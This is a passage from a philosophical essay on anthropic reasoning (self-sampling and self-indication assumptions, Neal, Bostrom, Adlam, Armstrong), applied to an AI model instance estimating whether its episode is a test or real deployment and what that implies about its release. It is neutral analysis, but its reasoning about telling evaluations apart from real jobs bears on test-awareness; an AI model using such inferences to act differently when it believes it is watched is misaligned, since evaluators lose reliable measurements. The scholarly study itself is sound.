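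Now suppose she had promised you a place however the coin landed. Being picked would then be no evidence about the coin, and a low room number would make you 99% confident of heads, as in the doomsday argument. Olum thinks that existing is like being picked at random, without such a promise. The promise makes you unusual, since most of the other subjects in a group of a thousand had none and couldn't reason as you do. To apply the version with the promise to your own life, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist and that most other people were not.

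He also points to a strange jump in the probabilities SSA gives. Suppose ten billion people exist if the coin lands tails, and a smaller number, N, if it lands heads. If N is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. If N is one or more, SSA without SIA gives heads a probability of 1/2 before you learn anything else. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly toward zero as N does.

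No actual pool of possible people or possible episodes exists, so a sceptic can reject the comparison. Neal gives a more ordinary case, the Sailor's Child. A sailor regularly stays with a woman in each of two ports, and both women want a child with him. He tosses a fair coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If he is to have only one, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and don't know whether he has another.

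Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child if the coin toss called for one and was certain to have a child if it called for two. You should therefore think it 2/3 likely that you have a half-sibling. Your mother would agree, and her reasoning about the coin involves no puzzle about her own existence. Later you find the guidebook and see that your city comes first. You would have been born in either case, so the probability returns to 1/2. The instance reasons in the same two steps, with the discovery that the episode is a test in place of the guidebook.

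Neal bases a general method on people like the mother, whom he calls companions. Two observers who share all their information and have fully discussed it should agree about matters of fact. For an instance in a test, the evaluator who set the test is a possible companion. She would have set it whether the deployment was going to be small or large, so she gives Small a probability of 1%. Under SSA, the instance gives Small a probability of 83% on the same evidence.

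Someone who accepts SSA can remove the disagreement by putting the tested AI and the evaluator in one reference class, as Neal shows for similar cases. Suppose each of the million tests has its own evaluator. The class then has 3 million members on Small and 1,002 million on Large, so being in a test and being an evaluator each favour Small by a factor of 334. Both now give Small 77%. But the evaluator now expects poor sales because she is a person testing the model rather than one of its deployed episodes. That is hard to accept, and it seems a better argument for SIA than the empty pool. Evaluators are real, unlike Neal's companions for cosmological problems, which are imaginary beings who live in the atmospheres of stars.

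### Ćirković's criticism

Ćirković considers SIA *ad hoc* because he sees no compelling reason to accept it apart from its effect on the doomsday argument. He also thinks it leads to bad science. Some evidence at the time suggested that stars with planets have an unusual chemical make-up. He argues that SIA would have drawn researchers away from the possibility that planets need special conditions, because it favours theories on which planets, and so observers, are common everywhere.

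Another of his examples is less convincing. SIA seems to favour 10⁹⁹ inhabitants per planetary system over 10⁹, though no star could supply the energy for so many. But as he says himself, SIA applies only when other things are equal, and the laws of thermodynamics already make the larger number extremely improbable. His objection is stronger when the prior is low but not negligible. Olum imagines a crank who believes that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes". To reject this theory, a believer in SIA must give it a prior so low that it remains improbable even after SIA weights it by that number. Olum suggests that perhaps we should trust theories less in proportion to the size of the universe they propose. Ćirković replies that this requires us to be far more confident that the crank is wrong than we are that ghosts don't exist, which he finds unacceptable. The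 presumptuous philosopher raises the same worry by settling a question in cosmology by counting observers.

For a model, the crank's theory would be that the developer secretly runs an enormous number of tests. Suppose an instance assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a trillion tests and otherwise expects a million tests. SIA raises the probability of a trillion tests to about one half. But the developer has a limited budget, and if a test costs one cent, a trillion tests would cost $10 billion. The instance therefore has ordinary grounds for a much lower prior, and those grounds get stronger as the proposed number of tests grows. No comparable budget limits the size of the universe, so this objection to SIA is weaker for a model than for a cosmologist.

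John Leslie raised a different difficulty, which Olum, Ćirković and Neal all discuss. In 1983 the astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets like ours can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose we learned of this theory first and then discovered that the Sun lies in that region. The discovery seems to support the theory strongly, but SIA had already lowered the theory's probability because it predicts few observers, and the discovery only reverses that reduction. The instance is in a similar position. A test is far more likely under Small than under Large, yet after the test Small ends up no more probable than it was at the start.

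Olum accepts the result but admits that it is quite counterintuitive. Ćirković thinks Olum merely restates SIA when he says the theory was improbable in advance because it predicted few observers. Neal offers an analogy that doesn't involve observers counting themselves. Suppose one theory is that a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes, and another is that it lives in all lakes. Finding the fish in a lake you already know to be acidic doesn't help you choose between them. You would have to look in a lake that isn't acidic. Similarly, someone who opens a test record and finds the model at work there learns nothing about how often customers use the model.

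### The cost of rejecting SIA

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that every view except SIA implies the doomsday conclusion and stranger ones. Suppose one possible world has 100 billion people and another has 100 quadrillion. If you are no more likely to exist in the larger world, you start out considering the two equally likely. You are certain to be among the first 100 billion people in the smaller world, but have only a one-in-a-million chance of being among them in the larger one. Learning that you are among them therefore favours the smaller world by a factor of a million. Only a prior preference for the larger world by the same factor, which SIA provides, could cancel this.

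Adelstein illustrates the problem with rejecting SIA by imagining an Adam who doesn't yet know that he is the first human. Adam thinks the first human is equally likely to have no descendants or enough to bring the total to 10 billion people. God then tells him that he is the first human. Unless Adam accepts SIA, he must now be almost sure that he will have no descendants. If God adds that He will create Eve, and that she and Adam will have those billions of descendants, unless twenty coins all land heads, an Adam who rejects SIA should confidently expect twenty heads.

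A less dramatic set-up can put an instance in the same position. Suppose the developer plans to toss ten coins after testing ends. The deployment will be Small if all ten land heads, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and Large otherwise. Under SSA, an instance in one of the million tests should raise its probability for ten heads to about 33%, even though the coins are fair and nobody has tossed them yet. Under SIA, its probability should stay at 1 in 1,024.

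Defenders of SSA have several replies. Bostrom accepts the analogous conclusion for Adam, denies that it requires any strange causation, and adds that good reasoning may mislead people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein answers that Adam shouldn't be confident in the first place, whether or not he turns out to be right. Ćirković distinguishes the physical chance of the coins, which hasn't changed, from the probability that a particular observer should assign to them. This is consistent, but it doesn't make the 33% any easier to believe. Defenders can also leave future people out of the reference class. Adelstein finds this parochial, and it doesn't help an Adam who doesn't know when he lives, because he can't tell which people are in the future.

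SIA has its own problem with coins. Suppose the developer tossed ten of them last year and would have run a billion tests instead of a million if all had landed heads. Under SIA, an instance in a test should give ten heads a probability of about 49%. Adelstein accepts results of this kind because present evidence often makes an improbable past event likely. For example, we believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because much of what we now observe would otherwise be hard to explain. The same reasoning doesn't apply to future events, because they can't explain evidence we already have.

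This defence is reasonable for someone who knows the date, but an instance may not know it. If the developer will toss the coins halfway through the model's life and run the extra tests afterwards, an instance that can't tell whether the toss has happened might be in one of those tests. Under SIA, that instance should favour ten heads whether it is running before or after the toss. Only an instance that knows it comes before the toss can ignore the extra tests and give ten heads a probability of 1 in 1,024.

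### Conditioning on the whole text

Neal's own theory, *full non-indexical conditioning*, is an alternative to SIA that avoids the doomsday conclusion, so Adelstein's claim about every alternative is a little too strong. In Neal's theory, you take into account everything you know, including all your memories, except that these memories are yours. Your evidence is only that somebody with exactly these memories exists. You then ask how probable that was on each hypothesis, which doesn't require a reference class.

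In one of Neal's examples, an experiment is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. Each subject goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that some subject recorded this sequence, a group of 20 becomes about seven times as probable as a group of one. Neal thinks this is wrong. You had to record some sequence, so the particular one shouldn't matter, but being recruited at all should favour large groups by more than a factor of seven.

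The mistake is to ignore most of the evidence. You know that someone with your hair colour, your tastes in music and food, and all your other traits recorded the sequence. Any one subject is so unlikely to fit that description that a group of 20 is about 20 times as likely as a group of one to include someone who does. A group of 20 is therefore 20 times as probable as a group of one, as SIA also implies.

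The two methods agree whenever your exact evidence is very unlikely to occur at all, which is almost always the case for people. Neal supposes that each of a person's 10¹¹ neurons stores only one useful bit, which gives 2 to the power of 10¹¹ possible sets of memories, vastly more than any plausible number of observers in the observable universe.

A model's evidence can be much less distinctive. Suppose the developer will run a certain arithmetic question from a public benchmark at least once under each of the three hypotheses, Small, Large and Heavy testing. Some instance is then certain to receive exactly this text, so an instance that reads the question and applies Neal's method should keep all its prior probabilities, however many times the question is run. SIA would raise the probability of Heavy testing from 1% to 91% if the developer ran the question a thousand times as often under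 that hypothesis as under the other two.

The two methods can also give different results for messages from customers. The table gives the factor favouring Large over Small when an instance receives a text that only customers send. Under SIA, this factor is 1,000 in every row.

| Chance that a given deployed episode has exactly this text | Factor for Large under full non-indexical conditioning |
|---|---|
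| One in a trillion | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 632 |
| One in a million | 1.6 |
| One in a thousand | 1 |

A long and unusual request is evidence of a large deployment because a billion episodes are much more likely to include it than a million are. A common greeting would appear in either case. But an instance that reasons this way can't learn from "olá" that many of its users write in Portuguese, which was also the problem with the narrowest reference class.

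The instance's evidence soon grows beyond a single word, though. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same question soon differ. After a few hundred words of reasoning, the whole text is probably unique. Under heavy testing, there are then a thousand times as many chances for that exact text to occur, so Neal's method gives the same factor of 1,000 as SIA. The instance would have changed its estimate of how heavily its developer tests because it had written a page of partly random words.

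Neal relies on a similar point about people. He argues that if a drug erased your memory between two awakenings, your experiences would still differ, perhaps because a fly on the wall crawled up one day and down the next. People bring so much detail to every moment that distinguishing their experiences never depends on such small details. For an AI instance at the start of a short question, small details can be nearly all that distinguishes it from other instances. This seems a reason to prefer SIA if one wants to avoid the doomsday shift.

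### How SIA can be pessimistic

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA leads to a doomsday argument of its own, which Adelstein summarises. We see no sign of other civilisations in space, so something, often called the Great Filter, must make civilisations that spread between the stars extremely rare. The filter may come early, for example if complex cells almost never evolve, or late, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves.

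The sky would look equally empty whether the filter is early or late. But if it is late, many more civilisations reach our present stage, and SIA favours that hypothesis because we might belong to any of them. Grace concludes that the filter is probably still ahead of us. The cancellation doesn't avoid this conclusion, because it applies to observers we know we are not, such as people born in the distant future. The extra observers in Grace's argument are at our stage, and nothing we know rules out our being one of them.

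Adelstein accepts that SIA makes a late filter more likely but doubts that we should expect doom. SIA also favours a universe with infinitely many people, and in such a universe the number of people at our stage may be infinite wherever the filter lies. And if a few civilisations get past the filter, they might run vast simulations of earlier life, which would contain many of the observers who seem to be at our stage. Adelstein calls these replies speculative. Neal applies his own method to the absence of visible aliens and reaches a somewhat pessimistic view of our prospects, though a less pessimistic one than the doomsday argument suggests.

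The same reasoning applies to a model that is one of several candidates for release. Suppose a developer releases five models. Either it tested 10 candidates, because most ideas failed before they reached testing, or it tested 1,000 and rejected nearly all of them. An instance in a test thinks the two cases are equally likely and doesn't know which candidate it belongs to. The chance of release is 50% with 10 candidates and 0.5% with 1,000, so at first it gives its own candidate about a 25% chance of release.

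If each candidate undergoes a million tests, there are 10 million tests with 10 candidates and 1 billion with 1,000. SIA therefore favours 1,000 candidates by 100 to 1, and the chance that the instance's own candidate is released falls from 25% to about 1%. Total deployment doesn't change, since the developer releases five models either way.

Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily avoid this result. Suppose customers use each released model a billion times, and an instance that accepts SSA counts the tests and deployed episodes of all the candidates. Tests make up 0.2% of these episodes if there were 10 candidates and 17% if there were 1,000. Being in a test is therefore about 84 times as likely if there were 1,000 candidates, and the chance of release again falls to about 1%. If the instance counted only tests, the chance of release would stay at 25%.

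The outcome also depends on how the developer divides its testing. If it runs a billion tests in total and spreads them evenly over however many candidates it has, SIA gives no extra weight to there being 1,000 candidates, and the chance of release stays at 25%. The reply from simulations also has a counterpart here. Suppose each candidate again undergoes a million tests before release, and each of the five released models undergoes another 100 million afterwards that look the same from inside. There are then 510 million tests if there were 10 candidates and 1.5 billion if there were 1,000, and 505 million of them belong to released models in either case. Under SIA, the instance should put the chance that it belongs to one of the five at about 50%. Unlike a civilisation wondering whether it is in a simulation, the instance could check this figure against the developer's records of how much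 it tests its models after release.

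## Should a tested model think of itself as a random draw?

The following case challenges both assumptions. A developer runs a million tests on a finished model and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the developer releases the model and customers use it a billion times; if tails, the developer withdraws it and nobody runs it again. Every instance knows this plan. The table gives the probability an instance should assign to release. Its second row uses the earlier figures, in which 80% of tests and 5% of real jobs look like tests.

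| What the instance knows | Release under SSA | Release under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about its episode | 50% | 99.9% |
| Its episode looks like a test | 6% | 98% |
| It is certainly in a test | 0.1% | 50% |
| It is doing real work | 100% | 100% |

Release would give the model 1,001 times as many episodes as withdrawal. Under SSA, that factor counts against release when an instance learns that it is in a test, so the instance becomes 99.9% sure of tails (withdrawal) before anyone has tossed the coin. Under SIA, the factor counts in favour of release from the start, so an instance that knows only that it exists is 99.9% sure of heads (release). An instance that only suspects it is in a test is 94% sure of withdrawal under SSA and 98% sure of release under SIA.

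### Confidence about a toss that hasn't happened

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, defends SSA after telling several stories that make it seem wrong. In one, Adam and Eve know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceives, they are the first two of billions, a very unlikely position for a random human, whereas if she doesn't, they are the only two humans ever. Although the ordinary chance of pregnancy is about one half, under SSA they should put it below one in a billion.

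In another story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. If a child would lead to 2 billion descendants, Adam should now expect a deer and put the chance of no deer at only about one in 100,000. The couple can even use the same trick to "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

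Bostrom denies that Adam controls the deer, even though it looks that way. Someone outside the reference class who knew all the same facts about the world would still give the deer a chance of one in 10,000. She and Adam disagree, so at least one of them will be wrong, and SSA doesn't determine which. To work out what would have happened if Adam had tried his scheme, Bostrom keeps the laws of nature and the earlier history the same and adds only the resolution. The deer are then where they would have been anyway, and none comes. Adam's resolution is evidence for him that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause one to come.

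So Adam is rational and almost certainly mistaken. Bostrom accepts this because the first two humans are in such an unusual position. The same defence could be made for the tested instances. If the coin lands heads, all million of them were wrong, but they are only one in 1,001 of the model's episodes. But if the developer repeated the whole procedure with many models and asked each one during testing, it would find that the confident answer "withdrawal" was wrong half the time.

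In Bostrom's UN++ case, which people might one day arrange, a world government in the year 2100 faces a series of possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that for every burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans ever born by, say, 1,000. SSA then lowers the chance of any one burst from 90% to about 1%. Bostrom replies that we have no reason to expect the bursts not to happen, because we have no reason to expect such a government to exist and carry out such a plan.

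That reply is weaker for a model, because a developer doesn't need a world government to set up the case. It could announce this afternoon that it will release the model unless it snows at head office on launch day, and it would only have to keep to that rule. If the chance of snow is 10%, a tested instance that accepts SSA should be 99% sure that it will snow.

The instance also knows the objective chance, which makes its confidence harder to accept. Under David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, your credence in an event should match its known chance unless you have "inadmissible" information, such as a reliable report from the future. Bostrom's example is Quantum Joe, the only observer so far. His device has a one-in-ten chance of outputting a zero, and any other digit will trigger the creation of 10,000 clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9% sure of a zero. Bostrom argues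 that the principle doesn't apply here because Joe's knowledge of his own position in history is inadmissible.

This makes SSA consistent with the principle, but the tested instance's information doesn't seem much like a report from the future. The instance has learned only that it is running before the toss, when the coin's chance is usually the best guide available. Bostrom himself calls the results deeply counterintuitive and suggests that we may need a version of SSA that avoids them.

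Schwarz's example in *Reasoning about doom* removes the future chance. He thinks the usual doomsday argument has too many other faults to show whether its way of assigning self-locating probabilities is sound. The argument considers only two possible totals for how many humans will ever live. If every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ starts out equally likely, then once we account for our birth rank, a total of exactly 100 billion is only about as likely as a total within 500 of 100 trillion. The argument also leaves out most of what we know, including that the population has been growing.

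In his replacement, *Doom II*, we have built a device that will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Nobody has been able to measure that digit. Under SSA, our early birth rank should make us almost certain that it is even.

A developer could make its release decision depend on such a digit. A tested instance would then be 99.9% sure of a fact about physics because it was being tested. It couldn't appeal to Leslie's view that the doomsday argument is weaker in an indeterministic world, because the digit already has its value. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that doomsday reasoning is meant for a broad mixture of small risks, not for one device with a 50% chance of killing everyone. That objection may hold for humanity, but a single decision often settles whether a developer releases a model.

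### Confidence from merely existing

SIA avoids all of these results, but it has an embarrassing implication of its own. Bostrom and Ćirković use a thought experiment to press this point against Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that their evidence supports equally. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them, but the *presumptuous philosopher* tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true.

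Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally likely, but he doubts they would. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to return ten tomorrow. You refuse, so you must think the chance that he will pay is below 10%. You still refuse if he promises ten million dollars, so your estimate must have fallen roughly in proportion to the size of the promise. Olum uses this analogy to justify placing less trust in theories of larger universes.

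Bostrom and Ćirković answer that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions, not little matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to propose an enormous universe. They then change the story so that the two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. The philosopher again favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one. The physicists run their experiment, which has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, and it supports the theory with fewer observers, but he still gives that theory only one chance in a million.

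An instance that doesn't yet know what kind of episode it is in can resist evidence just as strongly. Suppose the release depends on the digit, and the developer tells every instance that a 99% accurate measurement points to withdrawal. The developer is now 99% sure of withdrawal, but under SIA the instance is still 91% sure of release. Olum's reason for doubting large promises doesn't apply here, because a digit that leads to a large deployment is no less likely than one that doesn't.

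In the version with the coin, a better defence of the instance's confidence in heads is that it doesn't know the toss is still to come. Under SIA, it puts the chance that it is already doing real work at 99.8%, so nearly all its confidence in heads is about a past toss. If it learns that the toss lies ahead, its confidence in heads returns to 50%.

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) describes an example by the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin that has the same pattern. A universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilisations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows which kind they live in. An astronomer should think her civilisation is equally likely to be large or small, because half of all astronomers live in each kind. An ordinary citizen should think hers is probably large, because most citizens live in large ones.

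Every model has the same number of tests, so tests are like the astronomers. If 1,000 developers each follow the coin-toss plan and 500 models are released, about 99.9% of all episodes belong to released models, but only half of all tests do. Both of SIA's figures then match actual proportions. The presumptuous philosopher has no such population, because only one of his two theories is true and the observers in the other don't exist. The instance has no such population either if there is only one developer and one coin toss.

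*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) argues that SIA is nevertheless the better view and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. A LessWrong post, *the unpresumptuous philosopher*, argues that rejecting SIA leads to equally presumptuous conclusions, so the size of the shift can't count against SIA alone. The coin-toss case supports this, since each assumption produces a factor of exactly 1,001. But SSA, unlike SIA, gives the extreme answer to an instance that knows the coin is fair and still in the developer's pocket, which seems to me harder to accept.

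### Nobody drew this episode

Both assumptions treat the instance as a random draw from the model's episodes. A natural objection is that no draw took place. The developer runs the tests before deployment, when there are no deployed episodes to draw, and an episode set up by an evaluator could never have been a customer's job next year.

George Sowers made a similar objection to the doomsday argument in 2002. Suppose you are counting the balls in an urn that holds either ten or a million, and your boss interrupts when you have reached seven. You know only that the urn holds at least seven, because you would have passed seven on the way to either total. Sowers thinks a birth rank is like that count, because the seventh person can be born only after the fourth and before the tenth.

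Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, replies that what you can learn from the count depends on when the boss was likely to return. If every count up to the urn's total was equally likely, stopping at seven is evidence for the small urn. More importantly, SSA doesn't require a physical lottery, and it didn't require one for the prisoners in the blue and red cells.

Bostrom compares two versions of an experiment in a dungeon with numbered cells. A machine tosses a coin and makes ten people on tails or a hundred on heads. In one version, it makes them all at once. In the other, it makes one each day, in cell order, and each lives for a day. In both versions, people don't learn their cell number until noon. In the daily version, only the person made on the seventh day can be in cell 7, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know what day it is. Bostrom concludes that people in both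 versions should have the same beliefs in the morning.

An instance that has read only "please tidy up these accounts" is like someone in the dungeon before noon. It may know that tests come first, but not whether it is early or late. Its situation is closer to the dungeon than ours, because perhaps no human has ever wondered about the future of humanity without already knowing roughly when they lived.

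Even if this episode could never have been a customer's job, that doesn't settle what the instance should believe. Bostrom notes that if a known share of people carry an undetectable DNA sequence, you should use that share as the estimate of your own chance of carrying it. You could hardly have been the same person with a very different genome, but nobody thinks this makes the estimate unreasonable.

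A real random draw would still make a difference. Suppose an auditor waits until the model is no longer in use, picks one record at random from the complete archive, and finds a test. She should be 99.9% sure that the developer withdrew the model. Lacki accepts doomsday reasoning for an outside observer like the auditor, but not for someone reasoning about their own position. The auditor could have picked any record, whereas the million tests would have happened, with an instance in each, however the coin landed.

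The dispute is therefore about the billion episodes that may never happen. A defender of SSA must hold that if the coin is going to land heads, those episodes already count among the ones this instance might be in. She must also hold that the instance was going to be in some episode either way, so withdrawal would not have reduced its chance of existing. A defender of SIA must hold that withdrawal would have reduced that chance. On that view, before any evidence, this instance might never have run at all, and this was more likely if the coin was going to land tails.

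Someone who rejects both views will want the instance to give heads a probability of 50% both before it knows what kind of episode it is in and after it learns that it is in a test. But finding real work would have made it certain of heads, and if one possible discovery would raise the probability of heads, the other must lower it, as with the numbered balls. To keep both figures at 50%, the instance has to change its beliefs in some way other than ordinary updating, for example by switching to a different reference class when it learns that it is in a test.

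In the draft paper *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues prove a general result that "I exist" must be different evidence from "somebody exists" if your starting probabilities match the chances of a fair coin, still match them when you know the toss is in the future, and give every possible location some weight. An instance that trusts the coin before the toss and updates in the ordinary way therefore has to treat its own existence as evidence, as it does under SIA.

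They add that defenders of SSA sometimes reply that the conflict with chance nearly disappears in realistic cases, where there are many other observers. For the tested instance, this reply depends on counting other models among the observers. Adding one earlier model with a million tests and a billion jobs lowers the instance's confidence in withdrawal from 99.9% to 67%, and adding a thousand such models brings it back to about 50%.

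### Whether possible locations deserve equal weight

All of these figures weight every episode within an outcome equally. If the coin lands heads, a test gets 1/1,001 of the weight because one episode in 1,001 is a test. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that rationality requires this or any other way of dividing the weight.

Adlam separates uncertainty that is only superficially about your location from uncertainty that is purely about it. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is the superficial kind, because a physical process determined when you woke and you can estimate the time from what you know about sleep. In the pure kind, you know everything about the world except which of several people in it you are. Suppose someone replaces you with two exact copies, one with hair dyed blue and the other green, and neither has looked in a mirror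 yet. Each copy wonders which one she is, but no process placed "you" in one body rather than the other, so there is nothing for a probability to describe. Adlam argues that you may divide the probability between the copies in any consistent way, partly because a rule of equal weights gives different answers when the options are described differently. The earlier counts of episodes and tokens had the same problem.

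On this view, the tested instance need not accept the figure of one in 1,001, or expect withdrawal because it is being tested. Adlam sets aside cases like the coin toss, which mix uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about one's place in it, but she thinks her view favours keeping the probability for a fair coin at one half both before and after one learns one's location. That would give the instance 50% in both rows, but it would mean abandoning ordinary updating.

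On her view, the instance can still have grounds for its suspicions. Pure uncertainty requires observers who can't tell themselves apart from the inside. If only one episode contains this bland firm and this password, then whether an evaluator or a customer wrote the text is a question about how such texts arise, and the instance can use what it knows about both. If an instance had seen only "hello", which appears in many tests and many jobs, no particular answer would be required.

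Lacki objects that equal weights prove too much, because they can make solipsism almost certain. Suppose you give solipsism one chance in a billion. If about 100 billion people have lived, the chance of being you is one in 100 billion, but if you are the only conscious being it is 1. The probability of solipsism then rises to 99%. If you count moments instead of people, and assume that each observation takes 100 seconds and the average human life has lasted ten years, the evidence for being the only moment that exists is about three million times stronger.

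A tested instance can make the same mistake. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to this being the only episode its model will ever have, and divides the rest equally between heads and tails. If it asks how likely it was to be this particular episode, the probability that this is the only one rises to about two thirds. If it uses only the fact that it is in a test, the probability is about two in a million, because it would be just as certain to be in a test if its model had a million tests and no customers.

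The second calculation is safer, but the instance needs a reason to ignore the rest of what it knows. Lacki offers one by dividing the solipsistic hypothesis into more specific versions. A lone episode could have contained any of countless texts, so it was very unlikely to contain this one, and the solipsistic hypothesis loses its apparent advantage. Once the hypotheses are this specific, he argues, facts about one's own position no longer count directly for or against them. The tested instance stays at 50%, since its test would have taken place whether the coin landed heads or tails. Lacki also rejects SIA's enormous initial preference for large populations, so an instance that hasn't yet looked would also assign 50%.

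Azhar and colleagues defend equal weights, but only among observers in the same *subjective state*, meaning they have all the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. They argue that if a theory is true, treating yourself as a random member of this group gives the largest expected share of observers who predict correctly. When a theory allows several possible universes, they weight each by the number of observers in your state it contains.

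For an instance that is certain it is in a test, the probability of release is 50%, because there are equally many such observers on heads and tails. For an instance that has read only an opening line common to every episode, the probability is 99.9%. These are SIA's answers, reached without a wide reference class. They bring back the presumptuous philosopher problem, which affects a model more than a person because many of the model's episodes may really begin in the same state.

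Dogramaci and colleagues explore the opposite policy of giving less weight to locations where one would be deceived. Their motive comes from cosmology, where some theories imply that most observers with our evidence are *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance, last a moment and have false memories. If we weight all locations equally, we must either reject such a theory or conclude that we are probably deluded. Giving less weight to deluded observers would let us accept the theory and still trust our senses.

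Tests with invented firms and customers are an obvious candidate for this treatment. Suppose the instance gives each test a tenth of the weight of a real job. If the model has a million of each and the instance can't tell them apart, it puts the chance of being in a test at 9% instead of 50%. But once the instance is certain that it is in a test, the bias makes SSA's answer more extreme. Tests now have only 1/10,001 of the total weight if the coin landed heads, but still have all of it if the coin landed tails, so the instance becomes 99.99% sure of withdrawal. Under SIA, the tested instance stays at 50% even with the bias, because the bias reduces the weight of the same million tests whether the coin landed heads or tails.

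The bias creates another problem, which Dogramaci and colleagues illustrate with a coloured wall. You know that the wall will look red when you open your eyes, and you think there is a tiny chance of trick lighting. Nobody is deceived with their eyes shut, so the bias applies only after you look. You can therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal just by opening your eyes, even though you knew what you would see. Similarly, an instance might know that the firm's accounts will look genuine in both a test and a real job, yet go from 50% to 91% sure that the job is real just by opening them.

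One remedy is to give an instance less weight for its whole life if it is ever deceived. But suppose an evaluator will toss a fair coin to decide whether to slip a false document into the episode. Under this remedy, the instance should put the chance of the false document at 9% before the toss, so it is again giving a fair coin odds other than 50%.

It is also unclear which tests involve deception. Dogramaci and colleagues imagine someone who presses a button marked "red light" and sees a white wall turn red. If she counts as deceived because the wall isn't really red, the bias could lead her to believe that it is, even though she knows what the button does. An instance is in the same position if its developer has truthfully told it that the firm is invented. They considered defining deception by how inaccurate a rational observer's beliefs would be, but the bias is supposed to help determine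 which beliefs are rational, so the definition would be circular. They have no other general definition.

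## Betting and acting on the conclusion

A tested instance that accepts SSA gives Small a probability of 83%, and one that accepts SIA gives it 1%. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that these are correct answers to different questions, and that an agent can often work out what to do without choosing between them.

### Two questions about a hundred worlds

In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, Armstrong imagines running the universe many times, so that probabilities become proportions we could count. Half of the runs produce a small human population and half an enormous one. Of all the people with our birth rank, half live in small universes, which matches SIA. But if you pick one person at random from each universe and keep only the universes where that person has our birth rank, nearly all of those universes are small, which matches SSA.

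The second question would suit someone whom a time traveller had chosen at random from all of history. Being chosen would be a bad sign for the future, and not being chosen would be a very slightly good sign. Armstrong thinks people who worry about extinction are generally not asking this question, because no time traveller has chosen them.

The same two questions apply to the instance with the accounts. Its prior of 1% corresponds to 1,000 Small worlds and 99,000 Large ones. Each world has a million tests, so 1% of all tests are in Small worlds. If we instead draw one episode at random from each world, we get a test in about 500 of the Small worlds and 99 of the Large ones, so 83% of the worlds where we draw a test are Small.

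Only one of the hundred possible worlds is real. If they were instead a hundred real models, SSA would count all their episodes together and also give 1%.

Armstrong's earlier post *Anthropic probabilities* includes a third question, which Neal's full non-indexical conditioning answers: of the universes that contain an exact copy of you, how many are large?

A reader of *Solving the Doomsday argument* objected that counting copies fails if the universe is infinite, since every hypothesis may then contain infinitely many copies of you. Armstrong agreed that the infinite case is unsolved. An AI instance doesn't face this difficulty, at least if it counts only its own model's episodes, because their number is finite.

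### Two ways to keep score

Suppose every instance in all 100 worlds has to bet on Small or Large. One rule is to bet Small during a test and Large during real work. The other is always to bet Large.

| | Small if tested, Large if deployed | Always Large |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bets in the Small world | 1 million of 2 million | none |
| Correct bets in each Large world | 1,000 million of 1,001 million | all 1,001 million |
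| Average share of correct bets per world | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Correct bets in all 100 worlds | 99,001 million | 99,099 million |

The first rule has a better average per world, because it turns half the bets in the Small world from wrong to right and loses only a thousandth of the bets in each Large one. The second rule produces 98 million more correct bets in total. Both scores are accurate, and it is not obvious which one a single instance should care about.

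An old objection to the doomsday argument is that a Cro-Magnon could have used it and would have been badly wrong about the future of his species. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that the Cro-Magnon's position, like Adam's, was exceptional. This reply relies on the first kind of score. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right, even though every Cro-Magnon is wrong.

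Bostrom uses a similar count against Korb and Oliver, who complained about the argument's track record. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom guesses that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. Of these guesses, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, a record they called lousy. Bostrom points out that this is the boldest guess a believer would make at even odds, so it should be right barely more than half the time. If each person had guessed at most three times their rank, 667 would have been right, and if each had guessed at most thirty times, 967 would have been.

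This is a fair defence of the method as a policy for everyone, but it is less reassuring for an instance that knows it is being tested. Nearly all of the first rule's 99.4% comes from instances doing real work, which bet Large under either rule. The rules differ only in tests, where betting Small is right in one world out of 100.

### What a bet on Small is worth

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, leaves these probabilities aside and asks what an agent should do. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday. She knows that experimenters will wake her on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Whenever she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it.

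Let the price be x pounds. Her two wakings on tails are indistinguishable to her, so she will make the same choice both times. If she wants as much money as possible for some cause, she should add the two purchases together:

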